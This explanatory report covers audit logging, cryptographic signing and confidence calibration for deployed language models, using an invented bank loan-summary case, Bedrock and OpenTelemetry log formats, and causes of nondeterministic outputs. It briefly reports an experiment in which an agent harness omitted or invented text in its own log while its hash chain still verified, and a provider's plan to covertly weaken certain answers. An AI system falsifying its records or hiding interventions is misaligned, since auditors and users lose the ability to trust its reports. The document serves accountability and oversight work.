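# Decision logging, cryptographic signing and uncertainty estimates for deployed language models

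## Log records, digital signatures and confidence scores explained

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Banks, hospitals and law firms use these models for work they may later have to account for, and three techniques can help them do so. Logging keeps a copy of the model's inputs and outputs. Cryptographic signing makes later changes to that copy detectable. Uncertainty estimation gives an answer, or a single statement in it, a score that should reflect how likely it is to be correct. These techniques overlap little, as the following invented case shows.

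### A loan summary, one year later

Suppose a bank uses an assistant built on a language model to summarise loan files for its credit officers. For one applicant the assistant writes four statements: the applicant earns €5,200 a month, has worked for the same employer since 2019, has no other debts, and wants to borrow €240,000 over 25 years. The statement about debts is false, because page 11 of the file shows a car loan with €9,000 still to pay. The other three match the file. The officer reads the summary and the bank grants the loan. A year later the borrower has stopped paying, and an auditor asks the bank to account for the summary.

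The auditor has to find out what the assistant said, whether anyone has changed the record since, whether the record is complete (it includes every event the bank meant to record), and whether each statement is true.

A genuine record can contain a false statement. The bank may hold an exact copy of the summary, with proof that nobody has altered it, but this establishes only that the assistant wrote "no other debts". To learn that the statement is false, the auditor has to open the loan file. The log may also be incomplete. Perhaps the officer ran the assistant twice, the earlier summary mentioned the car loan, and the system stored only the later one. Every record in that log would be genuine and unaltered, but the log would still be misleading because it omits the earlier summary.

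### Log records and audit trails

A log record stores the input, output, time, caller and model identifier for one call to a model. The model identifier is the name or version string under which the bank requested the model or under which a model reportedly answered. Some assistants work as agents, taking several steps and using tools such as a database search. Each step then gets its own record, usually written by the harness, the program that runs the agent. Commercial services differ in which fields they store.

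*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events, such as training runs and deployments, with the decisions of the people responsible, such as approvals and waivers. An audit trail is therefore broader than a collection of log records. Tamper-evident means that a check can detect changes made after the record was written, but cannot prevent them.

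In a scenario from Ojewale and colleagues that is close to the loan case, a retail bank's assistant steers a customer towards a mortgage, and the underwriters later find it unsuitable for the customer's income. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live in that channel that day, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, who approved the rollout and whether anyone applied an emergency fix in between. The text of the conversation contains none of this information. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many organisations it is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

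Their remedy is a small set of fields that every event shares: an event number, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, a space for details, two hashes (explained below) and an optional signature. The shared identifiers are the most useful in practice, because an auditor can use them to find every event that concerns one deployment and put those events in order.

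Privacy is a reason to log less, so the part of the prototype that monitors a running model stores only hashes of each request and response, with at most a short preview. The full text is left to other logs with stricter access. If those logs are lost, the bank can still check whether a summary someone produces is the one the assistant wrote, but it cannot recover a summary that nobody kept. Even a complete trail may not explain why an error happened. If the bank had changed its prompt template two days before the loan summary, the trail would show the order of events, but people would still have to work out whether the new template caused the error about debts.

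### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a text of practically any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), nobody can feasibly construct a message to fit a given hash, or find two messages with the same hash. If a single letter in the loan summary changes, the hash will almost certainly change too. Someone who kept the old hash can then see that the text has changed, but not what it used to be.

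A hash chain links records in sequence by computing each hash from its own record and the previous hash. If the loan summary is record 500 of 1,000 and someone edits it, hash 500 no longer matches. Recomputing hash 500 moves the mismatch to record 501, and the same happens with each later record. However, someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from the edited record onward, and someone who deletes the newest records leaves a shorter chain that still verifies. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain also reveals truncation, but for records cut from the end, this is true only if the auditor got the latest hash from a source outside the log.

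A digital signature is a value that the signer makes with a private key and that anyone with the matching public key can check. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, signatures can detect unauthorised changes, identify the signer and give the recipient evidence to show a third party. Once the chain is signed, an intruder without the key cannot rewrite it unnoticed, but the bank still can if it holds the key. NIST's *Digital Signatures* page says a signature provides assurance that nobody modified the information after signing. This assurance does not cover changes made before then. The page also notes that in August 2024 the US government approved two signature standards that should withstand quantum computers, which matters for the records of a 25-year loan.

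A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one record in a log of a million without seeing other customers' records. The bank hashes every record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash is left at the top. To prove that the loan summary belongs to the tree, the bank gives the auditor the summary and about 20 neighbouring hashes, one for each level. The auditor uses them to recompute the top hash and compares the result with the original.

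To get a trusted timestamp, the bank sends a hash of the record to an outside timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams et al., 2001) sets out a protocol for this, which gives evidence that the data existed before a particular time. With a timestamp from the week of the loan decision, the bank can rebut the accusation that it invented the record after the borrower defaulted, but not that it invented the record that same week.

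All of these devices share that weakness, because they protect a record only from the moment it is sealed. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness omit or invent text as it wrote its log, and the harness's own hash chain still verified. An auditor who wants to know whether the log is complete needs a separate record of the same run, kept by a party outside the harness, such as the company that served the model.

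### Why a likely wording is not a likely truth

Even if the log is complete and nobody has altered it, it still contains the false statement about debts, which looks exactly like the statements around it. One might hope to identify it from the model's own probabilities.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole output *y* of *T* tokens, given a prompt *x*, is the product of the steps:

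$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Some vendors return token probabilities with the text, usually as logarithms; *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) names OpenAI and DeepSeek. These probabilities are not the chance that a statement is true, though readers can easily mistake them for it because they lie between 0 and 1 and require no extra computation.

The product of a sentence's token probabilities can't be read as the probability that the sentence is true, partly because the product shrinks as the sentence gets longer. Five tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.77, and twenty such tokens to 0.36, but a sentence isn't less true just because it is longer. Researchers often correct for this by taking the *T*-th root of the product, where *T* is the number of tokens, which gives 0.95 in both cases.

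Differences in wording are harder to correct for. If a model gives "has no other debts" a probability of 0.4, "has no outstanding loans" 0.3 and "owes nothing elsewhere" 0.1, their shared meaning has a probability of 0.8, but none of the sentences has a probability above 0.4. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this effect for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. "Computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability, so a right answer can lose to a wrong one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by computing uncertainty over meanings.

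But even the 0.8 measures only what the model tends to write after reading this file. If page 11 has little influence on the output, the model will produce "no other debts" run after run, with high probability and in several wordings, even though the car loan exists. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the probability that an answer is correct, given the question and the response, and sequence likelihood as the probability of the response, given the question. The difference is clearest when a model reasons its way to a wrong result, because the tokens that state the result can be highly likely given the faulty steps before them.

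Token probabilities carry some information about correctness. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) examined this relationship across three families of models and six benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, code and other subjects. Across questions in one benchmark, the likelier answers were usually more accurate, at least for models trained to follow instructions. Among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero, except on one mathematics benchmark. Loan files differ from these benchmarks, but if the pattern carries over, the bank could use token probabilities to decide which of a thousand summaries to check first. They would be little help in deciding which of ten summaries of the same file to believe.

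### Calibration and ranking

A claim is a statement in an answer that can be true or false on its own. The loan summary contains four. A confidence score is a number attached to a claim, or to a whole answer, that should reflect how likely it is to be correct. The score may come from token probabilities, or the user may ask the model to state a percentage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the same model can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Testing either kind of score requires the score for each item and a verdict on whether the item was correct. At the bank, someone has to check the file to reach that verdict.

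A score is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the claims scored *p* are correct. For example, about 90% of the claims scored 0.9 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of claims, so one claim is not enough to assess it.

The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the *N* items into *M* bins by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin *B*, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the items:

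$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with a confidence score of 0.9 and 40 with a score of 0.6. If 42 of the first group are right, their accuracy is 70%, which is 0.2 below their score. If 24 of the second group are right, their accuracy is 60%, which matches their score. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. Real values can be far worse. When Ma and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a set of hard arithmetic problems, it got 35% right. Scores based on the average probability of its answer tokens were far above that accuracy, with an ECE of 0.622.

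ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins. Suppose 50 claims have a score of 0.9, another 50 have a score of 0.5, and 35 claims in each group are right. If each group has its own bin, the ECE is 0.2. If one bin holds all 100 claims, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the errors cancel and the ECE is zero.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better:

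$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score penalises a wrong answer by 0.81 if its confidence score was 0.9, and by 0.36 if it was 0.6. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prefer it to expected calibration error (ECE) in one respect, because a tester can push ECE towards zero by giving every item the overall accuracy as its score, whereas the Brier score reaches its minimum only when the scores match the true frequencies.

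AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

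The table shows how two repairs to the original scores change the measures for the 100 answers in the ECE example. The first repair lowers every 0.9 to 0.7, and the second gives all 100 answers a score of 0.66, the overall accuracy.

| Scores given to the 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for sixty, 0.6 for forty | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 for sixty, 0.6 for forty | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 |
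| 0.66 for all | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |

Both repairs bring the ECE to zero, and neither makes it any easier to find the wrong answers.

The loan summary is a smaller example of the same point. If the assistant writes thousands of summaries, each with three true claims and one false one, a score of 0.75 on every claim is perfectly calibrated. But it gives the officer no reason to check the debts before the salary, and its AUROC is 0.5. If the true claims instead score 0.6 and the false one 0.5, the scores are poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.425, but an officer who checks the lowest-scoring claim in each summary will always find the error.

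Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment, since a good AUROC does not make the scores meaningful to a user. That seems right for a customer who sees "90% sure" on a screen. Ranking matters more to an officer who has time to check only one claim in four, and a bank that wants a rule such as "check everything below 0.8" needs both good ranking and good calibration. The bank is unlikely to find either figure in a model's documentation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The bank would have to measure calibration on its own loan files, using claims that its staff have checked by hand.

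## What Amazon Bedrock records when a model is called

A bank can rent a language model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock instead of running one on its own machines. Bedrock belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS) and offers models from Anthropic and other developers. It can write a log record for each call, and AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes the format. If the assistant in the loan case ran on Bedrock and the bank had already switched logging on, the auditor could reconstruct most of the disputed call from a single record.

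### One log entry, field by field

The table shows what that record might contain. The field names are Amazon's and the values are invented.

| Field | Value for the loan summary | What it tells the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 18 November 2025, 10:42:07 | When the assistant called the model |
| `accountId`, `region` | 123456789012, Frankfurt | Which of the bank's AWS accounts made the call, and in which AWS Region |
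| `requestId` | A unique string | Which call this was, if there were several |
| `operation` | Converse | Which Bedrock function the assistant used |
| `modelId` | A Claude Sonnet 4 version string | Which model the assistant requested |
| `identity.arn` | Role "LoanAssistant" | Who or what made the request |
| `requestMetadata` | Loan 48213, lending team | Whatever labels the bank chose to add |
| `inputBodyJson` | Instructions and the text of the loan file | What the model had in front of it |
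| `inputTokenCount` | 21,400 | How long the input was |
| `outputBodyJson` | The four statements | What the assistant wrote |
| `outputTokenCount` | 70 | How long the answer was |

The output body records what the assistant wrote, including "no other debts". The input body helps to explain the error, because the auditor can search it for the car loan. If it contains the text of page 11, the model was given the information and still got the debts wrong. If that text is missing, the fault occurred earlier, perhaps in the software that scanned the file. These faults need different repairs, and the auditor could not tell which had occurred from the summary and the paper file alone.

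The input body also contains some of the information that Ojewale and colleagues wanted for their mortgage investigation. It includes the prompt as the model received it and any generation settings the assistant put in the request, but not the version number of the prompt template or the name of the person who approved it.

The request ID matters if the officer ran the assistant twice. Bedrock writes a separate entry for each call, so a log that captured both calls would include the earlier summary, which mentioned the car loan. The log cannot show which of the two the officer read, so the bank's loan system has to save the request ID next to the text it displays.

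Bedrock identifies the caller by the name of the AWS role or user behind the request, along with the session name if there is one. If every officer reaches the model through the same assistant, this may identify only the assistant. The bank can fix this by putting a staff number in the session name or in the request metadata. The caller fills in only the request metadata, and Bedrock supplies every other field, so the reliability of a loan number in the metadata depends on the bank's own software.

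Token counts are mainly useful for tracking costs, and AWS gives a sample query that adds them up for each caller. The auditor can also use them to check roughly whether the model received the whole input. If a file of this length normally comes to about 21,000 tokens and the record shows 12,000, part of the file probably never reached the model.

An auditor can also check fields against each other. Amazon's sample entry would fail such a check, since it records a call in January 2024 to a model whose name contains a date in May 2025. The mismatch is harmless in documentation, but in a real log it would suggest that someone had edited or invented the record.

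Bedrock writes these records itself, so it would be harder for a harness like the one in Dai and colleagues' experiment to misreport a call in them than in its own log. However, the invocation log covers only calls to models. If an agent searches a customer database between two calls, the search result appears in the log only if the agent passes it to the model.

### Calls and content that the log can miss

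Invocation logging is off by default. A bank that turned it on after the borrower defaulted would find no record of the summary. The setting applies to one account in one Region, and the logs must be stored in the same account and Region. A bank that uses Bedrock in Frankfurt and Dublin has to set up logging separately in each.

Even with logging on, Bedrock captures only calls made through `bedrock-runtime`, one of the endpoints (network addresses) to which a program can send requests. AWS states that invocation logging does not currently capture calls made through another endpoint, `bedrock-mantle`, which accepts some of the same kinds of request. A developer could move the assistant to `bedrock-mantle` for technical reasons and unintentionally stop the logging, and the officers might notice no difference. An auditor who finds no entry for a loan therefore can't conclude that nobody asked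 the model about it.

The bank also chooses which types of data to log: text, images, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text or other content) or video. This choice affects the loan case if the assistant sends page 11 as a scanned image. For calls through the Converse function, Bedrock logs images and documents in Amazon S3, Amazon's file storage service, if the bank has enabled both delivery to S3 and image logging. If the bank logs only text, its records could include the instructions and the answer but not the page that contradicts the answer.

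A Bedrock log entry can hold an input or output body of up to 100 KB, which is about 100,000 characters of plain English text, or 33 pages at 3,000 characters a page. Many loan files are longer. Bedrock stores a larger body as a separate object in S3 and puts a reference to it in the log entry. The bank then has to preserve both, because the entry alone doesn't show the model's input. CloudWatch Logs, Amazon's other destination for these logs, doesn't accept larger bodies, so a bank that uses it also needs to name an S3 location to log long loan files.

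The model field may hold the ID of an inference profile instead of a model ID. An inference profile is a saved Bedrock setting that points to a model and to the Regions that may serve the request. If the profile ID does not include the model's name, the auditor has to find out which model the profile pointed to on the day of the call, so the bank should keep its own list of profiles. Even an exact model name may not be enough to reproduce the answer, as the next section explains.

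### OpenTelemetry's attempt at a common format

A bank that uses models from several companies will have logs in several formats. The main attempt at a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) declared the project ready for widespread production use and reported contributors from more than 2,800 companies. OpenTelemetry was already widely used for ordinary software, but its conventions for generative AI, which define the names and meanings of fields in a record of a model call, are much less settled.

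These records usually come from code in the customer's application, not from the model service. This makes them easy to use with many providers, but they depend on the information available to the application. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that the provider field reflects the "best knowledge" of the code that fills it in, and may not name the company that supplied the model. For example, a request in OpenAI's format may go to a service that hosts another company's models.

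The conventions improve on Bedrock's format by recording the model requested and the model that answered in separate fields instead of one. In OpenTelemetry's example, an application requests `gpt-4` and the response comes from `gpt-4-0613`, a dated version. If the bank's assistant requests a general name that the provider later points to a newer version, the response field lets the auditor see when the change took place. But OpenTelemetry recommends this field without requiring it, and the application can fill it in only if the provider reports which model answered.

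Once a customer turns on Bedrock's text logging, the log includes prompts and answers. But code that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions should leave them out unless the customer asks for them, because they are often large and sensitive. With this default, the bank would know that the assistant called a certain model at 10:42 and received 70 tokens in reply, but not that the reply included "no other debts".

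A customer who wants the text can put it in the record or store it elsewhere and keep a reference. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive data, since the customer can then let engineers see response times without showing them the applicant's salary. *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, advises firms to set clear rules on whether to keep full text, hashes, references or only the surrounding data. In the loan case, a hash alone would not preserve the words "no other debts".

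Monitoring also differs from keeping evidence in that it can rely on a sample of calls. An engineer measuring how quickly the assistant responds can keep one call in a hundred, but an auditor needs the call about this particular loan. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow sampling and let applications filter or shorten messages before recording them. They also let an application install its own function for saving message text, which should run even for calls that sampling would discard. The bank has to build that function or find a product that includes it.

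OpenTelemetry also has a place for quality scores, which Bedrock's log lacks. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an evaluation result with the name of the measure, a number, a label such as "correct" or "incorrect", and a free-text explanation. The label is included because the format does not define what the number means, and a 1 might mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions provide a standard way to carry an evaluation but do not perform one, so someone still has to produce the score.

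The evaluation applies to a whole response. If a reviewer marks the loan summary "incorrect", the bank cannot tell from the label which of the four statements is wrong. The reviewer could mention the debts in the explanation, but thousands of summaries would be hard to sort by such remarks with software. The bank could instead record four evaluations, one for each statement. The format has no field for linking an evaluation to a statement, so the bank would have to invent its own method.

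### Still in development in late 2026

All of these conventions still had the status "Development" in the autumn of 2026, so their fields may change. In June, version 1.42.0 of OpenTelemetry's general conventions moved the generative AI part to its own repository. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), the group in charge can now work without waiting for the general release cycle. Wang reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

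OpenTelemetry has already renamed some fields. *Gen AI*, its list of fields, shows that `gen_ai.system` became `gen_ai.provider.name` and that the prompt and completion token counts became input and output token counts. OpenTelemetry also removed the old fields for the text of prompts and completions without a direct replacement, so users now have to record that text another way.

Changes in field names can cause an auditor to miss records. The security specialist Fngi (2026) warned in *Day 29｜展望* that different software libraries may use different names for the same thing, and that a dashboard built on an old name can lose data without showing an error. Suppose the bank updated its software three months after the loan decision. A search for the new field names could then return every summary since the update but none from before it, so the disputed one would be missing. The bank can protect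 itself by noting which version of the conventions each record follows and by searching for old and new names together. This takes little effort if the bank starts early, but reconstructing the versions and names a year later is tedious.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are still worth using, because a shared vocabulary that changes now and then is easier to work with than a separate one for every provider. But they aren't a settled standard for evidence, especially as their defaults leave out the text that most disputes are about.

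### Audit logs and message text at other providers

An "audit log" often records who did what, while the text of the conversations is stored elsewhere, which buyers can easily overlook. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both gave large customers an audit log of events such as logins and settings changes, and a separate compliance interface for retrieving their staff's conversations. Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service comparable to Bedrock, could copy requests and responses into the customer's own database table if the customer turned this on.

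Microsoft similarly divides the records for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents and email. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes an audit record that lists the files Copilot consulted for a response. A separate compliance record in the user's mailbox contains the text of the exchange and the list of files. If the loan officer had used Copilot, the auditor would need the compliance record to read the summary. The audit record would help establish whether Copilot had opened the loan file, but a list of files cannot show whether page 11 influenced the answer.

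According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft's audit log for Copilot missed some file accesses until the company fixed the problem on 17 August 2025. For earlier dates, a file's absence from the log does not prove that Copilot never opened it.

A fuller list of files also carries a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's point that if the records show Copilot opened certain files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files, even if Copilot accessed them only briefly. In a dispute over one loan, the bank might then have to hand over documents about other customers that Copilot found in its search. This gives firms a reason to log less, besides storage costs and privacy.

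Customers may also want to log the model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the loan case, those steps might show whether the model noticed the car loan and dismissed it, or never mentioned it. But customers can log only what the provider sends them, and in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly returned a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. Bedrock's output body holds the model's response, so any steps missing from the response are also missing from the output body. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of tokens used for reasoning, from which the auditor could learn that the model used 900 tokens before writing its four statements, but not what those tokens contained. OpenTelemetry also has records of an agent's steps, such as planning and using a tool, but Wang notes that these do not reveal the model's private reasoning either.

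### Integrity, sources and confidence are missing by default

Neither Bedrock's entry format nor OpenTelemetry's list of generative AI fields includes a hash or a digital signature. Bedrock delivers its records in batches, as compressed files, to S3 storage that the customer controls. An employee with permission to replace those files could change "no other debts" to "one car loan, €9,000". The altered entry would still have its request ID and a plausible time, and nothing in it would show the change. To rule this out, the bank has to add its own protection, such as the signed cloud logs that a later section covers.

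The records also do not link a statement to its source. The input body may contain all 40 pages of the loan file, but no field connects the salary to page 3 or the debts to page 11. OpenTelemetry comes somewhat closer for systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to the model. Its fields include the retrieved documents, each with an identifier and a relevance score. If the search returned the page about the car loan with a relevance of 0.87, the auditor would know that the system had found it. But the score only measures how well the page matched the search, not whether the model used the page or interpreted it correctly.

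Bedrock's format has no field for confidence either. If a model returns token probabilities, they could end up in the output body, but for the reasons in the previous section they would not be the probability that a statement is true. A bank that wants a confidence score for each of the four claims has to split the summary into claims, compute the scores and store them with the request ID. It should do this at the time of the call, because a score computed a year later, perhaps with a different model, would not show what the officer could have known when the bank granted the loan.

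## Why repeating a logged call can give a different answer

Repeating a logged call can't reliably show whether the record is genuine, because a model can answer the same input differently from one minute to the next, and the same model identifier can refer to different systems on different days. Suppose an auditor repeats the loan summary call with the original input, settings and model identifier. The record could be genuine even if the assistant mentions the car loan this time, and it could be false even if the assistant writes "no other debts" again.

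### One prompt, a thousand runs

Some variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so repeated calls should in theory produce identical text.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a model whose weights anyone can download. This produced 80 distinct answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. If one of these answers had been logged, a single repeat of the call would have had at most a 7.8% chance of matching it.

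All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. At token 103, they began to differ on his birthplace: 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but after that the model was continuing two different texts, and the answers split further.

The loan summary is only 70 tokens long, and the Feynman answers had not diverged at that length. But a near-tie between two tokens can occur anywhere. If the assistant reasons for 900 tokens before it answers, a divergence in the reasoning could affect whether it takes the car loan into account.

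### How other customers' requests affect the result

Repeating a call can give a different answer because of rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4 and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

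This would not matter if the order were always the same. The parallel cores of graphics processors (GPUs) can finish in an unpredictable order, but the calculations that produce a token normally contain no step that depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab found that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. It concluded that many engineers were wrong to blame the cores' finishing order for language models' varying answers.

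The batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together, changes between calls. In a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for its own share of the work. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and combines the partial results. This changes the order of addition, which can slightly change the total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can reverse their ranking, and every later token depends on the one chosen.

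The bank's request might share a server with three others at 10:42 and with forty a minute later. The bank doesn't control or see how many requests share the server, and Bedrock's log has no field for this number.

Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by making the order of addition independent of the batch, which required changes to normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might split them into four pieces of 250 to suit the current load. The modified software always uses pieces of 256, leaving a last piece of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

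The modified software was slower. On one GPU, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with the standard software. With the first modified version, it took 55 seconds. Better attention code reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the approach the same month.

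Even this fix works only for a given combination of hardware and software, because another GPU or a newer library may add numbers in a different order. Reproducing the loan summary a year later would require preserving the whole serving system, which a bank that rents its model cannot do. The auditor can still repeat the call many times to estimate how often the error occurs. If 60 of 100 new runs leave out the car loan, the logged error is at least typical of the model. If none do, the error may have been rare, or the system may have changed since.

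### Changes behind an unchanged name

An auditor who repeats a call made under an alias, a general name such as `gpt-4`, may reach a newer model than the one that originally answered. A dated version such as `gpt-4-0613` should always refer to the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a fixed version. For instance, developers request Claude Fable 5 as `claude-fable-5` and have to check the provider's documentation to learn whether that name could later refer to a different model.

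A model's answers can change even when its weights don't, because they also depend on the servers and their software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 without any change to the model names.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. A misconfiguration on 25 August caused some servers to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. That week, new code for choosing tokens also exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The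 bug sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

On Bedrock, the routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, or about one in 550, and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms. But if the bank had made its loan decision in late August, the auditor could not have determined from any field in the Bedrock log whether the request for this summary was misrouted. The bank could search its stored outputs for stray Thai characters, but a misrouted request leaves no such obvious sign.

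Anthropic was slow to find the faults. Its tests missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped identify them. Customers shouldn't rely on a provider to announce such a fault in time.

Results vary more with open-weight models, which many companies host under the same name. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced outputs statistically incompatible with the original weights. One possible reason is quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save money.

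### When another model answers

Some providers deliberately pass certain requests to a different model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, explains that separate classifiers screened requests to Fable 5. If they flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as an attempt to copy the model by collecting its outputs, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it would tell the user each time. The rate depends on the work, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw a switch on roughly 8% of its tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

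Developers who called the model from their own software had to request this switching, or they got a refusal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the response's `model` field names the model that answered, a marker in the content shows where the switch took place, and the `usage.iterations` list records each attempt with its model and token counts. The paper recommends relying on the list because, after one switch, later turns of the conversation can go straight to Opus 4.8 without a marker.

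Two models can each write part of the same answer. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through, Opus 4.8 continues from the text already written. Fable 5 could write the applicant's salary and employer, and Opus 4.8 could write the false statement about debts. The `model` field would name only Opus 4.8, so the bank needs to log the full response, not just its text and one model name.

Automatic switching was not available on Bedrock at launch, so the bank's own software would have had to send a second request to Opus 4.8. Bedrock's log should then contain both the refusal and the answer.

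According to Anthropic's help pages, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, so summarising a loan application from a biotechnology firm might trigger one. The same pages later listed Opus 5 as the substitute for biology requests, so a repeated call could go to a different substitute from the original. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar switching for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

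At launch, Fable 5 gave customers no sign of intervention for one category of request. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company had planned to weaken, without telling users, answers about building frontier AI models, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods from Anthropic's documentation: changes to the prompt, adjustments to the model's internal activity, or light retraining. A response would have correctly named Fable 5 as the model but not disclosed the intervention. After protests, Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make these safeguards visible.

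On 12 June Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 because of a US government directive. During the suspension, customers could not repeat their logged calls to the model.

### Recomputing an answer to check the model

A customer can test the provider's statement about the model in several ways, the easiest of which needs only the returned text. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier perfectly detected 4-bit quantisation of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with an AUROC of 1.00. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

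Recomputation is more sensitive. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. For every 32 tokens, the provider compresses the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer into a 258-byte fingerprint. A verifier with the same model later runs the finished text through it and compares the resulting activations with those in the fingerprint. The comparison allows for small rounding differences, so a different GPU doesn't cause a false alarm.

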